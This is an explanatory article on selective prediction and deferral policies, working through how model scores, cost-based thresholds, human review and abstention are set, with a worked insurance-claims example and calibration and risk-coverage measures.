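# Selective prediction and deferral policies: how model scores become automated actions, human review or abstention

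## The parts of a decision system: score, threshold and action

Selective prediction means using a model's answer on some cases and withholding it on others. A deferral policy determines who or what handles the remaining cases. Organisations use the two together when they sort large numbers of cases by machine, such as insurance claims, medical scans or job applications, and cannot accept the machine's error rate on all of them. The model gives each case a number, called the score. A rule, called the action rule or policy, then uses the score to determine whether the case gets an automatic decision, a place in somebody's queue, or no answer.

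Selective prediction began with machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow published a paper on optimum character recognition in 1957, then *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which gives the best rule for refusing to classify and relates the error rate to the refusal rate. Chow assumed that the probabilities were fully known. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) dropped that assumption, adopted the name "selective classification", and asked which combinations of error rate and share of cases answered a learning algorithm can achieve. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017, usually cited as 2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced learning to defer, which accounts for the mistakes of the person who makes the final decision.

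### One claim, from form to outcome

A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 claims a week. For each claim, a model produces a score p, its estimate of the probability that the insurer should refuse the claim. Here, "should refuse" means that a full investigation would conclude in favor of refusal. Paying a claim the insurer should refuse costs 500, and refusing one it should pay costs 1,500, including the cost of appeals and lost customers. A staff review costs 30, so reviewing every claim would cost 300,000 a week.

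A customer reports a stolen bicycle. The insurer's model takes the claim form, the policy, a photo of the receipt and the customer's past claims as input, and outputs p = 0.30. If the scores are trustworthy, about 30 of every 100 claims that score 0.30 are ones the insurer should refuse. The score alone does not determine whether to pay this claim, refuse it or ask somebody.

The action rule determines what happens to each claim. Suppose the insurer decides by intuition to pay claims that score 0.1 or below, refuse those that score 0.9 or above, and send the rest to a reviewer. The values 0.1 and 0.9 are the thresholds, and the range between them is the review band. The bicycle claim falls inside the band, so a reviewer phones the shop, finds that the receipt is genuine, and pays the claim. If the lower threshold had been 0.35, the same score would have led to payment without review.

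The last stage, the outcome, is the hardest to observe. If the system wrongly refuses a claim, the insurer may learn of the mistake only if the customer appeals, and it may never discover that a claim it paid was bad.

*GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) gives a customer-service example with more than two possible answers. The model takes a question with a list of options and returns one probability per option. For a parcel that arrived damaged, with two photos attached, the illustrative output is refund 0.64, replace 0.21, escalate 0.11, ask for more information 0.04. An application that always takes the top option issues a refund. An application that acts only at 0.8 or above passes the case to a person. This second application escalates because no option scored high enough, not because of the 0.11, which is the estimated probability that escalation is the right answer to the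 question.

### Four actions and their fallbacks

In automation, the organisation acts on the model's output without a person deciding the case. In human review, a person who can see the model's output makes the decision. Deferral passes the decision from the model to another decider, usually a person but possibly another model. Abstention means only that the system gives no prediction or decision, regardless of what happens to the case next.

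Review and deferral both send a claim to a person, but they differ in what that person sees. In *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2026) describe human oversight as a person seeing the machine's prediction and accepting or overruling it. They contrast this with a system in which a routing function gives each case to either the person or the machine, and whichever gets the case predicts independently.

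Researchers use the terms "deferral" and "abstention" inconsistently. Punzi and colleagues note that researchers call the same routing function a rejection, deferral or abstention policy. Allahyar and colleagues use "deferral" for a step the application applies after the model has run, with any threshold, and "explicit abstention" for an extra option, "I don't know", that the model learned to select in training. An application can use both by accepting "I don't know" when it is the top option and deferring any other answer whose probability is below the threshold.

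Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, distinguish abstention, which is an answer, from escalation, which is a decision to send the case to a person. They tested 16 AI agent systems on 750 clinical audit cases, in which an agent reads a patient's record and returns yes, no, or one of two "indeterminate" verdicts. If the record lacks the data, "indeterminate" is the correct verdict and a clinician need not recheck the record.

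The distinction is sound, but ignoring it did no harm in their data. They compared a rule that used only the agent's stated confidence with one that also sent every indeterminate verdict to review, and expected the second rule to waste clinicians' time. Averaged over all the systems and reliability targets, the second rule sent slightly fewer cases to review, 48.9 percent against 53.0 percent. Indeterminate verdicts were correct only 49 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for definite ones, so an indeterminate verdict was a useful sign that the agent might be wrong.

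Abstention, whatever it is called, leaves the case undecided, and the customer with the missing bicycle is still waiting for an answer. Madras and colleagues point out that somebody must eventually decide every example, even when their system outputs PASS. An action rule that allows "no answer" is therefore incomplete until it specifies a fallback. A person can take the case, or the system can request more evidence, such as a police report, apply a safe default, or wait.

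The safe default depends on which mistake is worse. For this insurer, a wrong refusal costs three times as much as a wrong payment, so refusing every unclear claim would be a poor default, even though it sounds cautious.

Waiting is the easiest fallback to overlook. A customer who hears nothing for three months has in effect been refused, but the refusal doesn't appear in any error rate. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) guards against this in AI agents by requiring every hold to record the unresolved condition, an event that will reopen the case, a deadline, and what happens if the deadline passes: denial, escalation, or an explicit "unresolved" status that never permits the action. Every escalation must name someone with the authority to decide. When the missing evidence arrives, the system reruns all its checks, because other facts may have changed.

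The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) has a similar arrangement. An agent that abstains must give a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence or conflicting policies, and the abstention starts an escalation to a suitable person or group. For smaller doubts, the agent can ask a person a narrow question, with a default answer that applies if nobody replies in time. The insurer could copy most of this with little effort by holding the bicycle claim for 14 days pending the police report, then passing it to a named adjuster.

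### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

The standard notation comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener, who define a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The predictor f maps a case x to an answer. The selector g maps the same case to 1, which accepts the answer, or to 0, which rejects it:

$$(f,g)(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x)=1\\ \text{reject} & \text{if } g(x)=0\end{cases}$$

The general definition also lets g take values between 0 and 1, in which case the system accepts the answer with probability g. For the insurer, f gives "refuse" when p is above one half and "pay" otherwise. g equals 1 when p is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.

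Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) explain in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* that, in practice, g usually comes from a single threshold on confidence, and that a common measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to its top answer. With two possible answers, that is the larger of p and 1 − p, so a confidence threshold of 0.9 reproduces the insurer's rule exactly. But a single confidence threshold can only produce symmetrical cut-offs. Madras and colleagues describe a version that sets two separate thresholds on the score and sends everything between them to the outside decider. An insurer can then require more confidence to refuse a claim than to pay one.

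Coverage, written φ, is the share of cases on which the system uses the model's prediction. Selective risk, written R, is the average loss on those cases only. With Y for the true answer and ℓ for the loss from a given prediction,

$$\phi(g)=\mathbb{E}[g(X)],\qquad R(f,g)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi(g)}.$$

Conventions vary here too. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives "participation" as another name for coverage and applies its threshold to an uncertainty score, so the accepted predictions are the ones with low scores.

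Suppose that in one week the insurer's rule pays 7,000 claims automatically, refuses 500 automatically, and sends 2,500 to reviewers. Coverage is 7,500 / 10,000, or 75 percent. Suppose also that 210 of the automatic payments went to bad claims and 25 of the automatic refusals were of good ones. If every error counts as a loss of 1, selective risk is 235 / 7,500, or about 3.1 percent. If loss is measured in money, with 500 lost on each bad payment and 1,500 on each wrong refusal, selective risk is (210 × 500 + 25 × 1,500) / 7,500, or 19 per automated claim. The choice of loss matters because wrong refusals are about a tenth of the errors but account for about a quarter of the money lost.

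There is a trade-off between coverage and selective risk. If g accepts every input, the system is an ordinary classifier with an ordinary error rate, and if g rejects every input, the system makes no errors but saves no work. A system with low coverage can still be useful. In a 1974 survey reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), Laveen Kanal observed that a postal address reader could reject a substantial share of the letters and still be worth installing because it sorted so much mail correctly.

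A model's overall accuracy also doesn't determine the coverage it can support. In the clinical audits of Chatrath and colleagues, GPT-5.4 alone was right on 72.8 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5 percent. For the agent and reviewers together to reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. These review rates assume that reviewers succeed 90 percent of the time. Estimating combined reliability requires some figure for reviewer success, because selective risk excludes the rejected cases. The insurer's 3.1 percent, for example, doesn't cover the 2,500 claims sent to reviewers.

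Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies. For claims, with Y = 1 meaning that the insurer should refuse, it requires

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid p(X)=s)=s$$

for every score s that the model gives. Of the claims that score 0.9, about 90 percent should turn out to be bad. Exact scores rarely repeat often enough to check this one value at a time, so evaluators group predictions into bins. Allahyar and colleagues use the common summary, expected calibration error:

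$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number of predictions, acc(b) is the share of the bin's predictions that were correct, and conf(b) is their average confidence. Their 27-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 2.0 percent on a public leaderboard's hidden questions. If the 7,000 claims the insurer paid automatically had an average score of 0.03, about 210 of them should be bad. If an audit indicates that 420 were bad, the scores in that range are half what they should be, and the threshold was riskier than it looked.

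### Rejection for ambiguity and for novelty

A selector may reject a case because the evidence is evenly balanced or because the case is unusual. A threshold on the score is a good test only for evenly balanced evidence.

Ambiguity rejection applies when the evidence is balanced. Suppose a customer claims for a ruined kitchen ceiling under a policy that covers burst pipes but not slow leaks. The plumber's note describes a pipe that burst overnight, but the photos show stains that look months old, which would suggest a slow leak. The training data contain many claims like this and they split about evenly, so a score near 0.5 is correct. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out that more training data will not help with such cases, because the inputs may lack the fact needed to decide the claim. They also count errors as ambiguity when the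 model is too simple for the true pattern, such as when it uses a straight boundary where the real one curves. Ruggieri and Pugnana use the term more narrowly, for inherent randomness close to the decision boundary.

Novelty rejection deals with cases unlike the training data. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical system that withholds predictions for patients younger than those in its training set. The insurer's equivalent might be its first claim for a fire that began in an electric scooter's battery. The model has to extrapolate, and nothing pushes its score towards 0.5. If p happens to be 0.03, the rule then triggers payment without human review, even though the model had no good basis for that score. Hendrickx and colleagues list other sources of novelty, including broken sensors, gradual change in the incoming cases, and inputs designed to mislead the model.

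The usual defence against unfamiliar cases is a filter that compares each case with the training data before the predictor runs. This filter doesn't use the predictor's output, so it does little to catch ambiguous cases. An insurer worried about both kinds of case needs both tests in the selection function g, so that it automates a claim only when the claim resembles past ones and the score p lies outside the review band.

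The two claims also need different fallbacks. A reviewer who has only the same note and photos may judge the ceiling claim no better than the model did, a concern Punzi and colleagues raise about rejection in general, so that claim needs a surveyor's visit. The scooter claim needs someone who knows about battery fires, and once the insurer has settled enough such claims, it can add them to the training data.

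## Setting thresholds from the costs of errors and of review

The insurer picked its thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 by intuition, and neither is right. It already knows what each kind of mistake costs and what a review costs. Those costs and a claim's score determine the cheapest action for that claim.

### Chow's rule

The simplest version comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, every wrong answer costs 1, and every rejection costs d. Let m(x) be the probability of the most likely answer to case x. Giving that answer is wrong with probability 1 − m(x), so 1 − m(x) is also its expected loss, and no other answer has a lower one. Rejecting costs d for certain. The classifier should therefore answer when

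$$1-m(x)<d,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad m(x)>1-d,$$

and reject when the inequality runs the other way. At exact equality the two choices cost the same.

Minimising the expected loss on each case separately also minimises the total expected loss. The total is a sum over cases, and the choice on one case doesn't change the loss on any other as long as reviewers have time for everything they receive.

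With two possible answers, m(x) is at least 0.5, so the expected loss from answering is at most 0.5. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore require a rejection cost below 0.5, since the classifier would never reject at a higher cost. With four possible answers, the limit is 0.75. The same rule gives the rejection cost implied by any confidence threshold. If a customer-service application issues a refund only when its confidence is 0.8 or above, the threshold implies that handing the case to a person costs a fifth as much as a wrong answer.

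When some wrong answers cost more than others, the same argument works with the expected loss of the cheapest answer in place of 1 − m(x). Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, define that quantity as

$$r(x)=\min_{a}\sum_{y}P(y\mid x)\,\ell(y,a),$$

where ℓ(y, a) is the loss from answer a when the truth is y. The classifier answers if r(x) is below the price of rejection.

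### Unequal costs, without a reviewer

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the threshold for two possible decisions. Write c(i, j) for the cost of decision i when the truth is j, with 1 for "refuse" and 0 for "pay". Refusing is at least as cheap as paying when

$$p\,c(1,1)+(1-p)\,c(1,0)\;\le\;p\,c(0,1)+(1-p)\,c(0,0),$$

and solving for p gives the threshold

$$p^*=\frac{c(1,0)-c(0,0)}{c(1,0)-c(0,0)+c(0,1)-c(1,1)}.$$

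For the insurer, correct decisions cost nothing extra, a wrong refusal costs 1,500 and a wrong payment costs 500, so p* = 1,500 / 2,000 = 0.75. Without reviewers, it should refuse claims that score above 0.75 and pay the rest. It should pay a claim that scores 0.60, even though the claim is more likely bad than good, because paying loses 300 on average and refusing loses 600. Elkan gives the opposite example of a bank that rationally declines a large card transaction even though it is probably legitimate.

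Standard software doesn't make this adjustment automatically. The Python library scikit-learn uses a threshold of 0.5 by default, which its guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* describes as most likely not optimal.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters here, so doubling both leaves the threshold at 0.75. The costs don't have to be monetary. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

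Cost figures are easy to get wrong, though. Elkan criticises the cost table supplied with a well-known set of German loan data, in which lending to someone who defaults costs 5 and turning away someone who would have repaid costs 1. A bank that refuses a loan has the same cash whichever kind of applicant it refused, so Elkan argues that the two entries for refusal must be equal. The 1 is actually the profit on a good loan. The bank is 8 better off with four customers who borrow and repay than with four who cover each combination of decision and outcome once, but the difference according to the table is 6.

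The faulty table still gives the right threshold. With either version, the bank should refuse when the probability of default exceeds one sixth, because p* depends only on how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one for the same applicant. The insurer's 500 and 1,500 are differences of this kind, so they can be used to set thresholds, but adding them up doesn't give the insurer's profit.

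Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent transaction loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 purchase when the probability of fraud exceeds about 40 percent, and a $1,000 purchase when it exceeds about 4 percent.

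### Two thresholds, with a reviewer

Now give the insurer a reviewer who never errs and costs 30 per claim. Each claim has three possible actions, with these expected losses:

$$\text{pay: } 500p\qquad\text{refuse: } 1500(1-p)\qquad\text{review: } 30$$

Paying is cheaper than a review when p is below 30/500 = 0.06, and refusing is cheaper than a review when p is above 1 − 30/1,500 = 0.98. Claims with p in between should go to the reviewer. For the bicycle claim, with p at 0.30, paying loses 150 on average, refusing loses 1,050, and a review costs 30.

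The thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 automated too many decisions. At a score of 0.1, an automatic payment loses 50 on average, and at 0.9 an automatic refusal loses 150, while a review costs 30.

A review is worth most at 0.75, where paying and refusing both lose 375 on average. If L_P is the cost of a wrong payment and L_R the cost of a wrong refusal, a review band exists only while a review costs less than

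$$\frac{L_P\,L_R}{L_P+L_R}=\frac{500\times1500}{2000}=375.$$

Above that price no claim is worth reviewing, and the rule collapses to the single cutoff at 0.75.

The 500 and 1,500 are averages, and a mistake on a house fire claim usually costs more than one on a stolen bicycle claim. If both kinds of mistake cost ten times as much on a fire claim and a review still costs 30, the insurer should pay automatically only when the score is below 0.006 and refuse automatically only when it is above 0.998, which means people would review nearly every large claim.

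Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they get 5 percent of claims wrong, whatever the score. The expected loss from a review is then the fee plus 5 percent of the cost of the relevant mistake:

$$30+0.05\,[\,500p+1500(1-p)\,]=105-50p.$$

Paying is now cheaper than a review at scores below 105/550, or about 0.19, and refusing is cheaper than a review at scores above 1,395/1,450, or about 0.96. The upper threshold hardly moves, but the lower one triples because most claims with low scores are good, and a reviewer's only possible mistake on a good claim is the expensive one, refusing it. That risk adds 75 to the expected loss from reviewing a good claim, and automatic payment avoids it. On a claim that scores 0.10, paying loses 50 on average and a review loses 100. The insurer's original lower threshold was too high for a perfect reviewer but is too low for these reviewers.

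The bicycle claim should still go to a reviewer, because the expected loss is 90 with review and 150 if the claim is paid without it. At these prices, the review band disappears only when reviewers err on about 46 percent of claims. This calculation assumes a constant error rate, although reviewers find some claims harder than others.

### What more review buys

In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) apply the double-threshold rule starting from a fixed number of reviews, and search for the pair of thresholds that performs best within that limit. If the aim is to be right as often as possible, reviewing a case with score p removes an expected min(p, 1 − p) errors, so the reviews should go to the cases with scores nearest 0.5. With the insurer's costs, a review saves an expected min(500p, 1,500(1 − p)), so the most valuable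 reviews are of cases with scores near 0.75.

For their simulation they drew scores for 10,000 cases from three distributions. One had equal peaks near 0 and near 1, and the other two put most of the cases at one end. They tried 900 pairs of thresholds, with the lower one between 0.01 and 0.50 and the upper one between 0.50 and 0.99, and ran each pair 100 times. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of cases marked positive that are positive) with recall (the share of positive cases that the system marks). With TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives,

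$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

With the balanced distribution, the best F1 achievable by reviewing 20 percent of cases was about 0.93, and each further review added less. Precision rose steeply with the first few reviews and then levelled off, while recall climbed more slowly.

The insurer's figures show why the returns from review diminish. With a perfect reviewer, a review at 0.75 saves 345 after the fee, one at 0.10 saves 20, and one at 0.06 saves nothing. Muric and Minton's curve gives the best performance available for each amount of review, but choosing a point on it still requires putting a price on errors and reviews.

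In their results, the distribution weighted towards low scores needed much more review to reach a given F1 than the one weighted towards high scores. This is because F1 ignores true negatives, so it falls when positives are scarce. They attribute the difference to less confident predictions, but scores are equally far from 0.5 in both distributions, which mix the same two peaks in mirrored proportions, such as 70 to 30 and 30 to 70. With no review and a cutoff of 0.5, the model would be right on about 88 percent of cases in either distribution, but F1 would be about 0.91 in the one weighted towards high scores and 0.82 in the other.

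Their formal objective has a similar weakness. It counts only true positives, so marking every case positive would maximise it. They mention a safer alternative, the total number of correct decisions.

The framework assumes perfectly calibrated scores and reviewers who never err. Muric and Minton also applied it to their own system for matching database records, and obtained an F1 above 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3 percent of pairs. They had no correct answers for those pairs, so this F1 is an estimate that assumes the scores are calibrated, and nobody has measured the actual value. The insurer's case suggests that the assumption about reviewers matters a good deal, since a 5 percent reviewer error rate moved the lower threshold from 0.06 to 0.19.

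### Why maximising F1 moves the cutoff

Many teams choose the cutoff that maximises F1, which differs from the one that minimises cost. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that with calibrated scores, the cutoff that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1.

The half follows from the formula F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The denominator equals the number of cases marked positive plus the number that really are positive. Marking one more case with score s as positive therefore adds exactly 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2s to the numerator. This raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the current F1, so the case should be marked positive only if s is greater than F1/2.

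Since F1 can't exceed 1, the cutoff can't exceed 0.5, which is below the 0.75 that the insurer's costs require. If the insurer's refusals reached an F1 of 0.8, the F1-maximising rule would refuse every claim scoring 0.40 or higher. At 0.40, refusing a claim loses 900 on average, while paying it loses 200.

The cutoff also depends on the other cases in the batch. Lipton and his co-authors describe a case with a probability of 0.1. If it has the highest score in its batch, maximising F1 means marking it positive. In a large batch where every other case scores 0.5, the best F1 is about two thirds and the cutoff is about one third, so the same case is marked negative. Whether a claim was refused would then depend on who else had claimed that week. If a model has no information and gives every case the same score, marking every case positive maximises F1.

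*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) classes both F1 and accuracy as "improper" at clinically relevant thresholds that are neither 0.5 nor the share of patients who have the condition. A model with wrong probabilities can score better on an improper measure than one with correct probabilities.

### The same rule for language models

A language model that can reply "I don't know" has Chow's choice to make on every question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions and scoring answers to match. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model is right with probability q, the expected score from answering is

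$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. In Chow's terms, the cost of rejection is 1 − t.

The formula gives a penalty of 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. The paper prints 2 for 0.75, which would put the break-even point at two thirds. The insurer's cutoff of 0.75 comes from the same 3-to-1 odds, because a wrong refusal costs three times as much as a wrong payment.

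With t = 0 there is no penalty, so the scheme becomes ordinary right-or-wrong grading, and a guess can never score worse than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks listed in the paper give no credit for abstaining. The paper argues that this grading helps to keep models guessing when they should abstain.

The paper does not try to derive the threshold t from real harms because it says these depend on the problem, the application and the users. It recommends stating the threshold openly, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary, so that everyone faces the same rule. That is reasonable for an exam, but an insurer can't choose its threshold that way because claimants bear the consequences.

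### Setting an error target in place of a price

An organisation that can't put a cost on rejecting a case may prefer to limit errors and automate as many cases as the limit allows. Franc and colleagues proved that the same kind of rule is optimal for three goals: minimising total cost when the cost of rejection is given, maximising coverage subject to a ceiling on selective risk, and minimising selective risk subject to a floor on coverage. The rule accepts cases whose expected loss r(x) is below a cutoff and rejects those above it. If many cases fall exactly on the cutoff, the last two goals may require choosing among them at random.

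Suppose the week's 10,000 claims fall into four groups by the lowest expected loss that any automatic action would give: 5,000 claims at 5, 2,000 at 20, 1,000 at 50, and 2,000 at 150. The insurer wants to automate as many claims as it can while keeping their average loss to 10, so it should start with those that have the lowest expected loss. The first 7,000 average about 9.3, which leaves room for 125 of the claims at 50, chosen at random. Replacing any of these 7,125 claims with a riskier one would raise the average loss without automating more claims. The cutoff is therefore 50, the same cutoff the insurer would use if it set the cost of a rejection at 50.

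The equivalence means that any target implies a cost per review. Here the ceiling of 10 implies that a review costs 50. A perfect review actually costs 30, so the insurer loses an avoidable 20 on each of those 125 claims. The implied cost can also change with the mix of claims. If next week brings many more easy claims, the average falls, and the same ceiling then admits harder claims than before, even though reviews and mistakes still cost the same.

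The proofs assume the true probabilities are known. Hendrickx and colleagues caution that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the scores are inexact estimates.

### When people dispute the costs

The main objection to setting thresholds from costs is that often nobody can supply the costs. Franc and colleagues concede that the cost of a rejection is hard to set when it is in different units from the cost of an error, such as a doctor's hours and a patient's health. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives two harder examples. Criminal sentencing requires weighing wrongful imprisonment against wrongful release. In prostate cancer screening, a missed cancer can kill, while a false alarm can lead to needless treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, and patients differ on how to compare the two.

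Even the insurer's figures can be challenged. Its 1,500 for a wrong refusal covers appeals and lost customers, but not the harm to a family whose valid fire claim is refused. The family also had no say in setting that amount.

One reply is that any choice of thresholds implies costs for the errors, even if nobody states them. If a perfect review costs 30, thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 are optimal only when a wrong payment and a wrong refusal each cost 300. The insurer that chose those thresholds by intuition was therefore valuing a wrong refusal at a fifth of its own estimate. Flores and colleagues make the same point about accuracy; by their accounting, judging a screening model on accuracy means treating erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death.

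This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that any particular price is fair. An organisation may also decide on principle that a machine should never refuse a claim, which amounts to setting the upper threshold at 1. This can be cheap. At a score of 0.99, an automatic refusal loses 15 on average and a perfect review costs 30, so if 400 claims a week score around 0.99, the principle costs the insurer about 6,000 a week.

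A second reply is to work with a range of costs. Flores and colleagues show that for a calibrated model the best threshold equals a cost ratio, so a range of costs translates into a range of thresholds. Suppose the insurer's critics put the cost of a wrong refusal at 6,000 instead of 1,500:

| Reviewer | Wrong refusal costs 1,500 | Wrong refusal costs 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuse above 0.75 | Refuse above 0.92 |
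| Never errs | Review from 0.06 to 0.98 | Review from 0.06 to 0.995 |
| Errs on 5 percent of claims | Review from 0.19 to 0.96 | Review from 0.43 to 0.99 |

With a perfect reviewer the dispute hardly matters, since it affects only claims that score between 0.98 and 0.995. It matters a lot with fallible reviewers, who sometimes refuse good claims. A higher price on wrongful refusals then raises the expected loss from review, which the critics may not expect. The bicycle claim goes to a reviewer at a price of 1,500, but at 6,000 the insurer should pay it at once, because the expected loss is 150 from paying and about 248 from review.

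Ranges of thresholds are more useful for comparing models than for running one. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (counted as 0 or 1), is equivalent to an average of decision losses over every threshold from 0 to 1. Critics object that this average includes thresholds no doctor would use, so Flores and colleagues derive a version that averages only over a plausible interval.

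*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) scores confidence estimates used to decide whether to trust a language model's output, with separate scores for low, medium and high thresholds. In tests of six language models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the models' raw confidence scored 0.90 out of 1 at low thresholds, and an estimator built on the models' internal activations scored 0.91. At thresholds of two thirds and above, the scores were 0.54 and 0.80. Someone who knows only that mistakes would be serious, and so needs a high threshold, can therefore choose the activation-based estimator before setting an exact threshold.

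A third reply is to set error ceilings, which specify the harm directly. People who cannot agree on the cost of a wrong refusal might still agree that no more than 1 in 100 automatic refusals should be of valid claims. In the insurer's sample week, 25 of 500 automatic refusals (5 percent) were of valid claims, which was hidden by the overall error rate of 3.1 percent. But a ceiling limits only the average. An insurer can meet the 1 percent limit and still refuse some claims that have a 3 percent chance of being valid, as long as enough safer refusals offset them.

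In medicine the usual tool is the decision curve, which *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* counts among the essential things to report. It plots a quantity called net benefit against the threshold. For n patients and a threshold τ,

$$NB(\tau)=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

A doctor who orders a biopsy at a 10 percent risk of cancer accepts nine needless biopsies for each cancer found, so this threshold gives a needless biopsy one ninth the weight of a cancer found. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and that at this threshold a model flags 200 patients, 60 of them correctly. The net benefit per patient is the 0.060 cancers found minus one ninth of the 0.140 needless biopsies, or about 0.044. Biopsying everyone would give 0.080 − 0.920/9, or about −0.022, which is worse than the net benefit of 0 from biopsying no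 one.

If one model's net benefit curve is higher at every threshold that doctors and patients consider defensible, a hospital can adopt that model without settling how to weigh a missed case against an unnecessary biopsy. The choice of model depends on that disputed weighting if the curves cross within the defensible range. Net benefit in this form also covers only two actions, so a hospital that can send doubtful scans to a second reader has to account for the burden of that step separately. Whichever model it adopts, the hospital must still choose the risk at which to offer a biopsy, and two patients with the same score may reasonably disagree about that threshold.

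## Which scores are fit to set thresholds on

The insurer's thresholds of 0.06 and 0.98 are right only if its scores are true probabilities, and few models produce such scores without correction. Scores can rank cases in the wrong order or assign them the wrong probabilities. More labelled data can correct the probabilities fairly easily, but fixing the order usually requires a different score.

### Ranking and calibration

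A score ranks well if the cases the model gets wrong receive lower confidence than the cases it gets right. A cutoff on confidence then removes mostly errors. A score is calibrated if its values match how often the model is right. A score can rank well without being calibrated, and vice versa.

A perfectly calibrated model can be no help in choosing which claims to automate. Suppose 15 percent of the insurer's claims are bad, and a model with no information gives every claim a score of 0.15. The model is perfectly calibrated, because 15 percent of the claims with that score are bad. But since every claim has the same score, the cost-based rule treats them all the same way. If reviewers are perfect, the rule sends all 10,000 claims to review, which costs 300,000 a week. If reviewers err on 5 percent of claims, the rule pays every claim, including 1,500 bad ones, and the insurer loses 750,000.

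Subramani and colleagues show that calibration error can be a very poor measure of whether a score is fit to set thresholds on. They imagine a language model that is right half the time and two ways of scoring its answers. The first gives every answer 0.5, while the second gives 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. The first has a calibration error of 0 and the second has 0.25, yet any threshold between 0.25 and 0.75 on the second score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

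The insurer's score might rank claims well but be badly calibrated, for example by always equaling half the true probability that a claim is bad. A claim with a 10 percent chance of being bad would then score 0.05, so the insurer would pay it without review and lose 50 on average, more than the 30 a review costs. No claim would score above 0.5, so automatic refusals would stop. Thresholds of 0.03 and 0.49 would restore the right decisions, but the insurer would first need claims with known outcomes to discover the halving.

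Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, conclude that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction. This is true for a team that tries several cutoffs on labelled examples and keeps one that meets its target error rate among the accepted cases, because only the order of the cases matters. But a threshold of 30/500 is a probability, so comparing it with a score makes sense only if the score is also a probability. If the cost of a review later rises from 30 to 40, an insurer with calibrated scores can recalculate its lower threshold as 40/500, or 0.08, while an insurer whose scores only rank claims well has to go back to its labelled claims.

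### The risk-coverage curve

Researchers compare rankings with a risk-coverage curve. They sort the cases by confidence, accept them one at a time from the top, and compute the selective risk after each. Take ten cases, and suppose the model is wrong on the ones ranked 6th and 10th:

| Cases accepted | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among them | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
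| Selective risk | 0 | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.200 |

The selective risk is 0 at half coverage and 0.2, the model's overall error rate, at full coverage. In between, it jumps when the first error is included and then falls as more correct answers are added.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) condenses the curve into one number, where lower is better. For N cases it is the average of the selective risks:

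$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_{(i)},\qquad R_{(i)}=\frac{\text{errors among the }i\text{ most confident cases}}{i}.$$

Here the AURC is about 0.075. If the confidence scores put the cases in random order, the expected selective risk would be 0.2 at every coverage, so the expected AURC would also be 0.2. The best order, with the two errors last, would give 0.031. A model can therefore lower its AURC either by ranking its errors better or by making fewer of them.

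Its treatment of individual errors is more contentious. An error at rank k enters every selective risk from k onward, so it adds

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=k}^{N}\frac1i$$

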